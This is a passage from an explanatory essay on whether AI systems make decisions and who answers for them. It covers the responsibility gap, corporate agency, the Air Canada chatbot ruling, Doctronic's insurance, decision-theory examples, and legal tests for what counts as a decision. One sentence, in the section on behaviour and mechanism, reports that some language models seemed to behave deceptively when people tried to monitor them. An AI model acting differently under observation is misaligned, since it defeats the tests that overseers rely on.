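She goes too far in claiming that probability gives no information about an individual case. A patient deciding whether to have an operation wants to know how often it succeeds in people like her, and a surgeon who refused to tell her because every patient is unique would be no help. The patient can fairly object if the system ignores relevant facts about her, but a system that reads her whole record might overlook fewer than a hurried doctor would.

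### The responsibility gap

The case that has generated the largest literature concerns harm. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can do damage for which it is fair to blame nobody. His reasoning runs:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. With ordinary machines, somebody has that control. The operator answers for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for one that does not.
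3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it follows, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. So it is unfair to hold either of them responsible, and nobody else is left.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The makers may be able to prove that the lift keeps average waiting times low, but they could not have predicted this wait. Occasional errors are part of the design of a lift that learns this way, so they do not show that anyone built it badly. Matthias thought that society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the responsibility gap.

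Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war, using the case of an autonomous weapon that does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The designers built the weapon to choose for itself, the officer who sent it could not control what it chose, and the weapon itself cannot be punished. It would be unfair to blame the officer, but the dead would be wronged if nobody were held responsible. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

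The third step of Matthias's argument fits most language models poorly. Their weights do not usually change during use, so a developer can test the same model that patients will encounter. They are unpredictable for other reasons, such as the variety of user inputs, the randomness in choosing tokens and the results that tools return. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates the responsibility gap for AI agents on the basis of this unpredictability, arguing that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control.

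Responsibility does not require complete control, however. Dog owners lack complete control over their dogs, but the law can still hold them liable for the harm their dogs cause. A company can also foresee how often its system will err, even if it cannot predict which patients will be affected. Reviewing physicians have already questioned some of the renewals that Doctronic's system recommended, so the company could hardly claim to be surprised if a later one went wrong.

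List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, adapts a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that further limits how often a gap arises. On this definition, a gap exists only if a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. If a patient conceals a symptom that no careful doctor would have discovered, nobody would blame a doctor for the renewal, so when an AI makes the renewal, any resulting harm is bad luck and not a gap.

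Matthias considered having a human expert verify each result and take responsibility for it. His example was software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, and he pointed out that a place with an expert to check every diagnosis would not need the software. The dignity argument faces the same difficulty, because some patients can get a diagnosis only from an AI system.

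### Accepting responsibility in advance

The simplest reply to Matthias is that whoever deploys a system remains responsible because they chose it to do the job. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) raises this possibility because regulators have so far relied on people inside firms to foresee and control risks, which is harder with autonomous systems. A clinic that chooses software to handle its refills would then answer for the refills, even if no one there could have predicted a particular one.

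According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), existing tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, can generally allocate responsibility if either the user has a high degree of control over the output or the maker can foresee the uses and harms. It is harder to apply when the user has little control and the maker can foresee little, as may happen when an agent chooses its own steps in an open-ended task. Doctronic's service is an easier case because its task is narrow enough for a pharmacist to identify the risks.

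For the harder cases, List suggests strict liability, under which an owner or operator pays for any harm the system does, even if nobody was careless. Owners would then have a reason to make systems safe and to insure against the remaining risk. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Holding the officer in Sparrow's case responsible would then be less unfair, because the officer would have volunteered.

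A person can volunteer in advance to pay for something, explain it or resign over it, but volunteering cannot make her guilty of it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List, similarly argues that agreements to transfer liability plausibly fill a gap only where there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. Liability rules can ensure that victims get compensation, and perhaps an explanation, but may leave them with no one to resent.

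Firms also have reasons to avoid accepting responsibility. *No One to Blame* (2026), an interview study, describes how they use disclaimers, terms of service and design choices to shift blame towards users or the system itself. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warned that sharing accountability across an organisation often leaves no one accountable. There may also be no firm to pursue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an agent could keep running after its owner dies, or that its controllers could hide behind anonymous shell companies, and argues for developing ways to hold the AI itself accountable. Responsibility can still be assigned, but these problems give lawmakers a reason to assign it before a system goes into use. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

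### Companies that answer for their decisions

Corporations are a good test of this view because they have no brain or consciousness, and yet they make decisions and courts hold them liable. Sometimes no individual inside one made the decision either. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a puzzle called the discursive dilemma, which a hiring panel can illustrate. The panel will appoint a candidate who is skilled, reliable and experienced, and it votes on each criterion separately:

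| | Skilled? | Reliable? | Experienced? | Would appoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each criterion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Panel appoints |

All three members think the candidate is unsuitable, but under the procedure she gets the job. It would be equally strange to say that nobody decided to hire her or that Ana did.

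List thinks that organisations of this kind are agents in their own right, with states that work like beliefs and goals. He uses the 1987 sinking of the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* to show why this matters. Almost two hundred people died, and an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company. But the law did not treat the company itself as responsible, and no individual's share of the blame matched the harm. Holding the company responsible could have closed that gap.

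List argues that an entity is fit to be held responsible if it can judge its options as right or wrong and act on those judgements, has the information it needs to do so, and controls what it chooses. A well-run company can meet these conditions through its compliance department, ethics committee and managers. Outsiders can challenge it with reasons and get reasoned replies. List sees no barrier in principle to an AI system meeting the same conditions, though he does not claim that any existing system does. Until one does, he would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if legal representatives take full responsibility for it.

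Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject corporations as a model for AI. The two differ in an important way, as List acknowledges, because companies are made up of people, while people only design AI systems and set them going. When a customer demands an explanation from a company, an employee can give it, and a fine takes money the company wants to keep. A legislature could give an AI system a bank account and a right to appear in court, but someone would still have to make it care about either. A company might also want to put its riskiest system into a separate legal entity with little money.

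The example of corporations therefore refutes the claim that only a being with a single human mind can answer for a decision. It is weaker evidence that software could do so by itself, because a company answers through its people.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A court may give little weight to the distinction between a company and its software, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline refused because another page of its website ruled out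 applications after travel.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said the airline was "in effect" arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a phrase often attributed to the airline itself, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

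Moffatt could hold Air Canada liable even though no employee had chosen the false answer, which is a problem for the view that a machine's selections inevitably leave a responsibility gap. But the ruling rests on negligence, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. An airline that could prove careful testing might have a better defence against the same claim, though under strict liability that proof would not help. The tribunal also did not consider whether the chatbot had decided anything. The chatbot described a refund policy but had no power to grant a refund, so the case is about who answers for a machine's statements and only indirectly about decisions.

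In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The representative would not refund the fare but could take Moffatt's complaint and pass it to someone able to fix the fault, which the chatbot could not do for itself.

### Malpractice cover for Doctronic's system

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review, which cites a report by Politico. If the system renews a drug that a competent doctor would have stopped, the patient should be able to claim compensation much as she could from a doctor.

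The *standard* of accountability may be the same even if the AI itself is not accountable. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that tort law still treats AI systems as objects that cannot bear responsibility. Any claim therefore has to be against the company or a doctor, with the insurer paying on their behalf. This still gives an injured patient a source of money and, if premiums rise after claims, gives Doctronic a reason to prevent errors.

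But insurance is only part of how a doctor answers for her work. She also has to face the patient, and the licensing board can question her and stop her practising. Someone else has to take on those duties for the AI. Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic, which is a reasonable substitute for taking away a licence. But neither the agreement nor the insurance policy provides a person who can explain to the woman why the system renewed her thyroid drug.

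### Whether AI cannot decide, or should not decide alone

Suppose two neighbouring states use identical copies of Doctronic's system, but one makes the company answer for every renewal and the other makes nobody answer. If deciding required answerability, only the first state's copy would be making decisions, even though both copies ask the same questions and renew the same drugs. It makes more sense to say that both copies decide whether patients get their drugs, and that the second state is reckless to allow this with nobody answerable.

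A defender could reply that in the first state the *company* decides, using the system as its instrument. That description is reasonable, and courts need it. It also gives the woman a better answer than "nobody decided", because she can hold Doctronic to its renewal. But it identifies who is responsible for the outcome, and the system could still have determined that outcome. Writers on this side of the dispute often describe AI systems as deciding. The subtitle of Susienka's article is *What's Lost When AI Decides*, and Matthias attributed the loss of an imaginary Mars vehicle to "a decision taken by the machine's control software itself".

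The arguments from answerability therefore make a strong case that nobody should delegate a consequential decision to an AI system unless somebody has agreed to answer for it, but they do not show that AI systems cannot decide. A solvent company with a working complaints process may be enough for a routine refill, though Susienka has good reason to want a judge who decides a prison sentence herself.

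A person named as responsible for a system's decision can answer for it only if she knows enough to explain what the system did and has the authority to correct or suspend it. Otherwise she may just take the blame for its faults. If the clinician named on one of Nolla's acne prescriptions cannot find out why the app chose a particular cream, or cannot stop it from choosing the same one for the next patient, the patient can sue the clinician, but the clinician cannot answer for the prescription.

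## The view that AI systems already decide, to differing degrees

If the clinician named on one of Nolla's prescriptions did not choose the cream, the app is the obvious candidate. It would not have prescribed anything if the patient had reported a pregnancy. Many computer scientists and some philosophers think that deciding consists of this kind of sensitivity, in which a system selects one option but would have selected another if the facts or the likely results had been different. On their view, AI systems already decide, some far more fully than others.

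Their definition is functional. It covers what a system does and how it responds to change, and leaves open what the system is made of and whether it experiences anything. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, answers the objection that AI systems are made of simple parts by quoting the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who describes a person as an assemblage of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each of them "a mindless mechanism". If such parts can make up someone who decides, then pointing out that a language model only multiplies numbers does not show that it cannot decide.

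### A refill as an expected-value problem

Decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, gives this view its basic vocabulary. A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. To find the *expected value* of an action, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EV(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × V(outcome)

A hypothetical prescription refill service has three options. Approving a refill scores +1 if the drug is safe and −100 if it is unsafe. Refusing scores −1, because the patient goes without a drug she probably needs. Passing the case to a doctor scores −0.2 for the delay and the doctor's time.

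| Action | Expected value at a 2% chance of harm | Expected value at a 0.5% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | −1.02 | +0.495 |
| Refuse | −1 | −1 |
| Pass to a doctor | −0.2 | −0.2 |

At a 2% chance of harm, approval is worth (0.98 × 1) + (0.02 × −100) = 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, so the system passes the case on. At a 0.5% chance, approval is worth 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495, so the system approves.

For any risk p, approval scores (1 − p) − 100p, or 1 − 101p. This is better than the −0.2 for referral to a doctor whenever p is below 1.2/101, about 1.19%. Refusal is never the best choice while a doctor is available. If no doctor is on duty, the system can only approve or refuse, and the cut-off rises to 2/101, about 1.98%. The system would therefore send a patient with a 1.5% risk to a doctor if one were on duty, but approve her refill an hour later if the doctor had left. That may be bad medicine,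 but it follows from the scores, because the best choice depends on the available alternatives as well as on the patient.

A whole policy has an expected value too. Suppose that of every 100 patients, 80 have a 0.5% risk and 20 have a 2% risk. Approving everyone scores 19.2 (80 × 0.495 + 20 × −1.02). Referring everyone to a doctor scores −20. Approving the low-risk patients and referring the rest scores 35.6 (39.6 − 4). This last policy scores 16.4 points more than approving everyone, but a system can follow it only if it can tell the two groups apart. So if one extra question would separate them, asking it is worth up to 0.164 points per patient. On the functional view, a system that asks the question for this reason is doing part of what a careful doctor does.

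A language model that handles refills probably does no such sum, and neither do most doctors. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few conditions of consistency behaves *as if* maximising expected value on some scale. (One condition is that, of any two options, either one is better or the two are equally good. Ruth Chang's hard choices are meant as counterexamples.)

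That makes it possible to treat a system as a decision-maker without finding any arithmetic inside it, but it also counts too many things as decision-makers, because almost anything maximises something on a suitable scale. A stone at the bottom of a well, for example, maximises its depth. The functional view needs a further condition to exclude the stone, and its defenders have proposed several.

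### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics. From the design stance, one uses what the thing was built to do, as people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one assumes that it has beliefs and goals and works out what it would sensibly do. Someone playing against a chess program cannot follow its circuits and may know nothing about its code, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen because it is trying to win.

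His criterion, as List quotes it, is that an intentional system is anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". The word "usefully" excludes the stone, because we can already predict everything it does from gravity, and attributing to it a wish to be low down would not improve the prediction.

The design stance is enough to predict what a simple refill questionnaire will do. If the programmers wrote a rule that stops any patient who reports fainting, anyone who knows the rule can predict the result. The intentional stance becomes useful when a system handles cases that no rule covers. Suppose the man with heart failure mentions that he now sleeps in his armchair, and the system asks whether he gets breathless lying down. Someone could predict that question by assuming that the system is trying to avoid unsafe renewals, but not from the items on the questionnaire.

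Critics object that this makes agency depend on the observer. List replies that successful prediction can be evidence of agency without being its definition, much as the success of explanations that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists. Hattiangadi, who denies that language models have beliefs, could instead explain a model's sensible-looking answers by saying that it reproduces patterns in text written by people who did have beliefs. That explanation would not make the intentional stance any less useful for predicting the answers.

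List sets two further conditions for free will, and both are reasonable conditions for a decision. The system must have alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and goals must make the difference to what it does. Someone who knocks over a lamp while sleepwalking does not meet these conditions. The refill service meets the first because it has three alternatives. The Anthropic experiment that replaced a model's internal pattern representing Texas is the right kind of evidence for the second condition, though it concerned state capitals and not prescriptions.

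### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a definition of an agent that does not require beliefs or goals. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, summarise its three conditions. An agent and its surroundings affect each other (interactivity). It can function without direct outside control (autonomy), and it can learn from past interactions and refine what it does (adaptability).

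Wissuchek and Zschech add a fourth condition, goal-directedness, which Floridi and Sanders did not require. They take it from Barandiaran's work on minimal agency and apply all four conditions to several kinds of AI. A program trained on labelled examples to sort loan applications responds to its inputs and may run unattended, but it cannot alter its own objective. A system trained by reinforcement learning also adapts, by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards. They rate systems built on large models highest, since these can also break a broad goal into smaller tasks.

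Their case for adaptability is weaker than the rest. They credit large models with it partly because of "continuous training", but developers do the retraining. Similarly, when a hospital rewrites its refill protocol every year, the hospital has adapted, not the protocol. Whether an AI system is adaptable therefore depends on whether the people who maintain it count as part of it, which the next definition addresses.

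### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock of exactly the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve can, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

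They explain the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so 25% of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of reaching the cheese is (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 70%, compared with 30% if it chooses left.

An experimenter can now change the setup. If she puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, a mouse that has learned about the change should go left. If she leaves the cheese alone but makes the ice so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, the mouse should also go left, to end up on the right. A mouse that only headed towards the smell of cheese would get this second case wrong.

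The same experiments can show what the mouse's goal is. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects what it eats. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues' algorithms use the results of many such experiments to identify which variables in a system are decisions and which are goals, under certain assumptions about how rational the agents are and how their choices connect to their goals.

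Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat by itself as an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater, so they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished policy is usually frozen.

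A *fixed credit score* gets the same result as the thermostat. Suppose a bank uses one to screen refinancing applications, and people it refuses start to default on their existing loans from the same bank. Refusals now lose the bank money, but the formula keeps giving the same applicants the same scores. If the bank's analysts notice the losses and change the formula, the bank and its analysts are the agent. Until then, the formula still determines who gets refinancing.

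An *AI agent* is harder to classify. Suppose one handles refills through a pharmacy's software, and an update makes the "renew" command cancel the patient's other prescriptions. If someone tells the agent about the update, or it sees the cancellations in the command's results, a capable agent may well stop using the command and alert a pharmacist. The numbers in its network are as fixed as the credit score's formula, but its behaviour has changed because the effects of its action have changed.

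Kenton and colleagues class people as agents because people usually adapt once they know that their actions have new consequences, and because it is easy to inform them in ordinary language. Both reasons now apply to many AI agents. A strict critic could object that an AI agent's policy stays the same when it adapts, because the full policy already maps every possible text, including news of the change, to an output. But a similar description fits a person, whose brain already disposes her to respond in certain ways to whatever she might hear. A test that failed the software on this ground would seem to fail the person too. An AI agent may still adapt to one change and miss another, and only experiments can show how reliable it is.

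People can also fail the test. A doctor who approves every refill on her screen, and would keep doing so after learning that a drug had become dangerous, does not count as deciding.

Kenton and colleagues admit that the answer depends on what a model of the situation includes. If a diagram of Doctronic's service leaves out the doctor, the order that depends on her approval will show up as a decision. The level of detail matters too. They describe a learning system with an "actor" that picks actions and a "critic" that estimates how good each one is. A detailed model of this system contains two agents and a coarser model only one, and both are accurate. Likewise, "Doctronic renewed the drug" and "Doctronic's software renewed the drug" may describe the same events at different levels of detail. The coarser description is usually more useful for questions of liability, since the company has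 the insurance.

### Agency in several dimensions

Most of these conditions come in degrees. A system can respond to one change in its circumstances or to thousands, and plan one step ahead or fifty. So many people who hold the functional view have stopped looking for a dividing line between agents and everything else.

Facal reports that Jeff Sebo proposed three levels of agency at the Montreal symposium. *Minimal agency* is goal-directed behaviour by something that interacts with and adapts to its surroundings. *Intentional agency* adds beliefs, desires and intentions. *Rational agency*, which he associates mainly with adult humans, adds the ability to reflect on one's beliefs and desires and revise them for reasons. Sebo thinks it unhelpful to ask whether AI systems are "really" agents, because different levels matter for different purposes. Minimal agency is enough to describe how many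 living things behave, while questions of moral status and responsibility depend more on the other two.

A ladder suits some cases badly, though, because a system may be strong in one respect and weak in another. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper from the University of Michigan that they updated in July 2026, treat each agent as a point in a space with many dimensions. They list seven capacities:

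1. *Representation*: detecting and representing the surroundings, one's own state and the available actions.
2. *Goal-directedness*: having or acquiring goals and using resources to reach them.
3. *Expectation*: combining the first two to assign expected values to actions.
4. *Decision-making*: selecting and starting an action on the basis of expected value or some other criterion.
5. *Planning and self-monitoring*: working out a sequence of actions over time and carrying it out.
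6. *Learning*: noticing when results differ from expectations and revising the expectations.
7. *Autonomy*: exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

The fourth entry is close to the full functional view of deciding, and it does not require consciousness. Chai and Railton themselves say that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and emotion, and that people still set most of the goals.

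Chai and Railton's examples of low-level agents include a sponge larva, which has only the beginnings of a nervous system but can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place on a reef to settle. A grain of sand may follow the same path in the current, but its movement serves no purpose. They think agency must have begun at about this level. If it evolved from things that had none, even the earliest and simplest agents must have solved problems well enough to survive. This is a good reason to expect degrees of agency in living things, but a weaker one for machines, because engineers can make large jumps from one design to the next.

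In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung gives five dimensions of agency: goal-directedness, autonomy, the power to affect the world directly, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Davidson's followers take the last to be essential to action, but Dung treats it as one dimension among others, so a system could score low on it and still have a good deal of agency. Someone who holds that deciding requires a mind would answer that a system with high scores on the other four is still only a very effective machine.

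Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, have a more practical aim, which is to help regulators match oversight to the system. They grade four properties from 0 to 5:

- *Autonomy* runs from a system that acts only as a person dictates to one that needs no oversight at all. At level 3 it does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical choices.
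- *Efficacy* combines how much a system can change with where it acts. A simulation counts for least, a setting in which people must carry out its suggestions for more, and the physical world for most.
- *Goal complexity* rises from a single goal that the system pursues directly to many subgoals that it must balance and put in order.
- *Generality* is the range of tasks it can do.

In their examples, AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. On the same four measures, a Waymo driverless car gets 4, 4, 4 and 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a language model that newer ones have long since replaced, got 3, 3, 4 and 3. AlphaGo's low marks show that a system can be very good at a task without having a high degree of agency.

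The scale for efficacy fits prescriptions poorly. A prescription sent directly from one computer to another is neither a suggestion for a person to carry out nor a robot's movement, but it can do as much damage as a robot. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grades heuristics and expect others to refine them. They are right that a model's surroundings matter as much as the model. The same language model has little efficacy when it can only draft a refill for a doctor and much more when it can send the refill itself.

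### Rating three systems

Chai and Railton's seven capacities describe the thermostat, the credit score and the AI agent more fully than a single test does. The ratings here are rough judgements based on how such systems usually work. The AI agent is hypothetical and can question patients, search their records and send refills.

| Capacity | Thermostat | Fixed credit score | AI agent for refills |
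|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Low: one temperature | Medium: many facts about the applicant, none about its own options | High: the patient's answers and records, its progress and the tools it can use |
| Goal-directedness | Low: holds a temperature that someone else sets | None: it estimates risk, and the goal is the lender's | Medium: pursues an assigned goal around obstacles, but does not choose its ends |
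| Expectation | None | Low: predicts default, but puts no value on lending or refusing | Medium: can compare likely results, though not always consistently |
| Decision-making | Low: on or off at a fixed point | None alone; low if the lender adds an automatic cut-off | High: renews, asks another question or passes the case on |
| Planning and self-monitoring | None | None | Medium: orders its steps and retries a failed search, but errors can build up |
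| Learning | None | None until analysts change the formula | Low to medium: adjusts during a case, but keeps little afterwards unless it has a memory |
| Autonomy | High, within one task | Low if an officer reviews each score; high if refusals are automatic | Low while a doctor approves each refill; high once nobody does |

Adding these ratings up would be a mistake. The thermostat rates high on autonomy because nobody supervises it, not because it is sophisticated. The other two systems' autonomy ratings depend on what their owners allow, and could change without any change to the software.

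The AI agent is well ahead on representation and on selecting actions, but weak on learning and on the source of its goals. Critics such as Rehak think the source of its goals disqualifies it from making decisions at all. On the functional view, this lowers one of its seven ratings, and a loan officer who follows her bank's instructions would also be rated lower on that criterion.

The credit score has the least agency of the three for most purposes, yet it could cause someone to lose a home. A system's degree of agency is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

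### Do the definitions admit too much?

If a sponge larva is an agent, critics may feel that the functional view holds only because it defines the word so broadly. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, from which a generation of computer scientists learned the subject, defined an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat and a mousetrap both easily fit that definition.

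Chai and Railton see little reason not to call a larva or a robot vacuum cleaner an agent, as long as everyone keeps its limits in mind. This is consistent, since on their account being an agent brings neither rights nor blame. But it weakens what the functional view can claim. "The AI decided to refuse your loan" may be true in the sense that a vacuum cleaner decides to turn left, but a borrower who hears it will think that something considered her case. To avoid misleading her, the bank would have to say what the system took into account and what would have changed the result.

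Bent (2025) argues in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that the word has already become too loose for research. In one conference paper, the "agents" were language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while in another paper at the same conference they were programs trained by reinforcement learning to play games such as hide and seek. Wooldridge and Jennings, who helped make the word popular, warned in 1995 that it might become a "noise term".

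Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent. It must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep track of its surroundings from one interaction to the next. A robot vacuum cleaner meets these requirements, but simple chatbots and classifiers do not. Bent then grades the systems that pass on five dimensions.

The requirements would make research papers easier to compare, but Bent does not apply them consistently. Bent excludes expert systems, which apply rules that programmers wrote by hand, partly because they cannot learn. But learning is not one of the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner qualifies even though Bent says it cannot improve with experience.

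A stricter definition of "agent" would also not settle what counts as a decision. On Bent's definition, a credit score with an automatic cut-off is a classifier rather than an agent, but it still determines whether someone gets a loan. Rules that apply only to "AI agents" in this sense would not cover it. For consequential decisions, it is safer to start from how the output affects people and use the degree of agency to choose the safeguards.

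### Can behaviour mislead about mechanism?

Two refill systems could give identical answers for their first thousand patients while using different criteria. One refers patients to a doctor when their kidney function is falling. The other has learned that most such patients attend one kidney clinic, and refers anyone whose record has that clinic's code. Nobody could tell the systems apart by their results until the clinic changed its code and the second system started to approve dangerous refills. Babushkina's classifier, which recognised wolves by the snow, had the same kind of fault.

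Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued in Montreal that sophisticated behaviour alone does not settle whether something is an agent. Kenton and colleagues partly agree, so their definition depends on what a system *would* do after a change as well as what it has done. An experimenter who altered the clinic's code in a test file would catch the second system before it harmed anyone.

That helps only if she thinks of changing the code. Nobody can try every possible change, and the most important ones may be unexpected. Language models add a further difficulty. Chai and Railton note that some have seemed to pass tests by behaving deceptively when people tried to monitor them. If a system behaves differently when it detects a test, even a well-designed experiment can give the wrong answer.

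Kenton and colleagues give an example in which knowing how the parts connect is not enough either. A system that recommends articles may push readers towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. An earlier paper by Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, and other colleagues proposed preventing this by rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the reader predicts instead of real clicks. Whether that works depends on where the model came from. If engineers built it from records of past clicks, a change in how people react to the articles would change the model and, through it, the recommendations. The system would still be adapting to its own influence on readers, although the original diagram did not show this.

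So the objection succeeds against anyone who judges a system by its past results. It does less damage to the functional view, because the two refill systems still differ in what they would do. Researchers may have to look inside a model as well as test it to find that difference. Even if both kinds of evidence favoured a system, people who think deciding requires a mind could still say that it lacks understanding, but they would need to explain what understanding adds that neither kind of evidence can show.

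### What can a court or a hospital do with a matter of degree?

A judge has to find for one side, and a hospital has to either let a system send prescriptions or not. A rating such as "medium on four capacities and high on two" seems unlikely to help either of them much.

Laws can set thresholds for things that vary by degree. Most American states set the blood alcohol limit for drivers at 0.08%, and Utah sets it at 0.05%, though drunkenness doesn't begin at exactly either figure. Utah's agreement with Nolla already sets a similar threshold by requiring the app to reach a certain rate of agreement with physicians before it moves up a stage. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly suggest that periodic review may be enough oversight for a system that does one narrow task, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it.

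The comparison with alcohol is limited because a breath test measures one thing, while agency has between four dimensions, on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's list, and eight, on Wissuchek and Zschech's, with no agreed way to measure any of them. Waymo's car is rated above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy but below it on generality, so the ratings do not establish which has more agency overall. Someone has to choose which dimensions count for a given purpose, and reasonable regulators could choose differently.

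Sebo's advice to ask about specific capacities is more useful than adding them into a total. A hospital choosing a refill system needs to know whether the system notices a new symptom, whether it stops when records conflict and how often it approves something unsafe. A court deciding who should pay for an injury can ignore the system's degree of agency if the law already makes the company liable. That degree would matter if someone asked the court to hold the AI itself responsible. The evidence would then have to cover List's demanding conditions for responsibility, which a thermostat and a credit score clearly fail.

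When Utah moves a group of medicines from Phase One to Phase Two, Doctronic's software can stay exactly as it was, with the same capacities to represent, plan and learn. On the functional view, the change is in whether the state has delegated the selection to the software, and for any particular refill it either has or hasn't.

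## How the law tells a decision from a recommendation

Judges and lawmakers have to define "decision" because many legal rights depend on there being one. A person can usually appeal against a decision, demand reasons for it or require an official to stand by it, but a recommendation gives them little to appeal against. Utah avoided the problem by waiving some of its rules for Doctronic. Elsewhere, courts and legislatures have distinguished decisions from recommendations in different ways. Two of the three judges in an Australian tax case asked whether someone had mentally reached a conclusion. The EU's highest court looked at how strongly a credit score affects a loan. Lawmakers in Britain and California look at what a person adds to the machine's output, while the EU's AI Act starts from the outputs a system produces and what people use them for.

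### A conclusion in somebody's mind

Joseph Pintarich filed four years of tax returns late, and in late 2014 he owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the Office to cancel the interest. An official discussed the request with both men, then typed some details into a template for bulk letters and had the letter sent without reading it. In the letter, the Office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a sum it described as including interest. Pintarich gave his bank a copy, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the Office decided that he still owed nearly all the interest.

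The outcome of *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, depended on whether the letter was a decision. Both sides accepted that the Office could not decide the matter again if it had already cancelled the interest. All three judges agreed that the letter's natural meaning was that the payment would settle the whole debt.

The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, nevertheless ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel interest needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The official had not reached a conclusion about the interest. He did not think he had the authority to cancel so much, though he did. Since nobody had decided to cancel the interest, the letter did not bind the Office.

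The judge who first heard the case had applied a stricter test. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), a commentary on the case, he looked for signs of deliberation, assessment or analysis by the official. A person can hardly analyse an application in a second, even if they can reach a conclusion that quickly.

The majority's test is close to the philosophical view that deciding requires a mind. In *Pintarich* the test protected the Tax Office, although requiring someone to think about a person's case might seem to protect that person. The majority accepted that the result might look unfair, but thought such a mismatch between an official's intentions and a computer's letter was "unlikely to arise very often".

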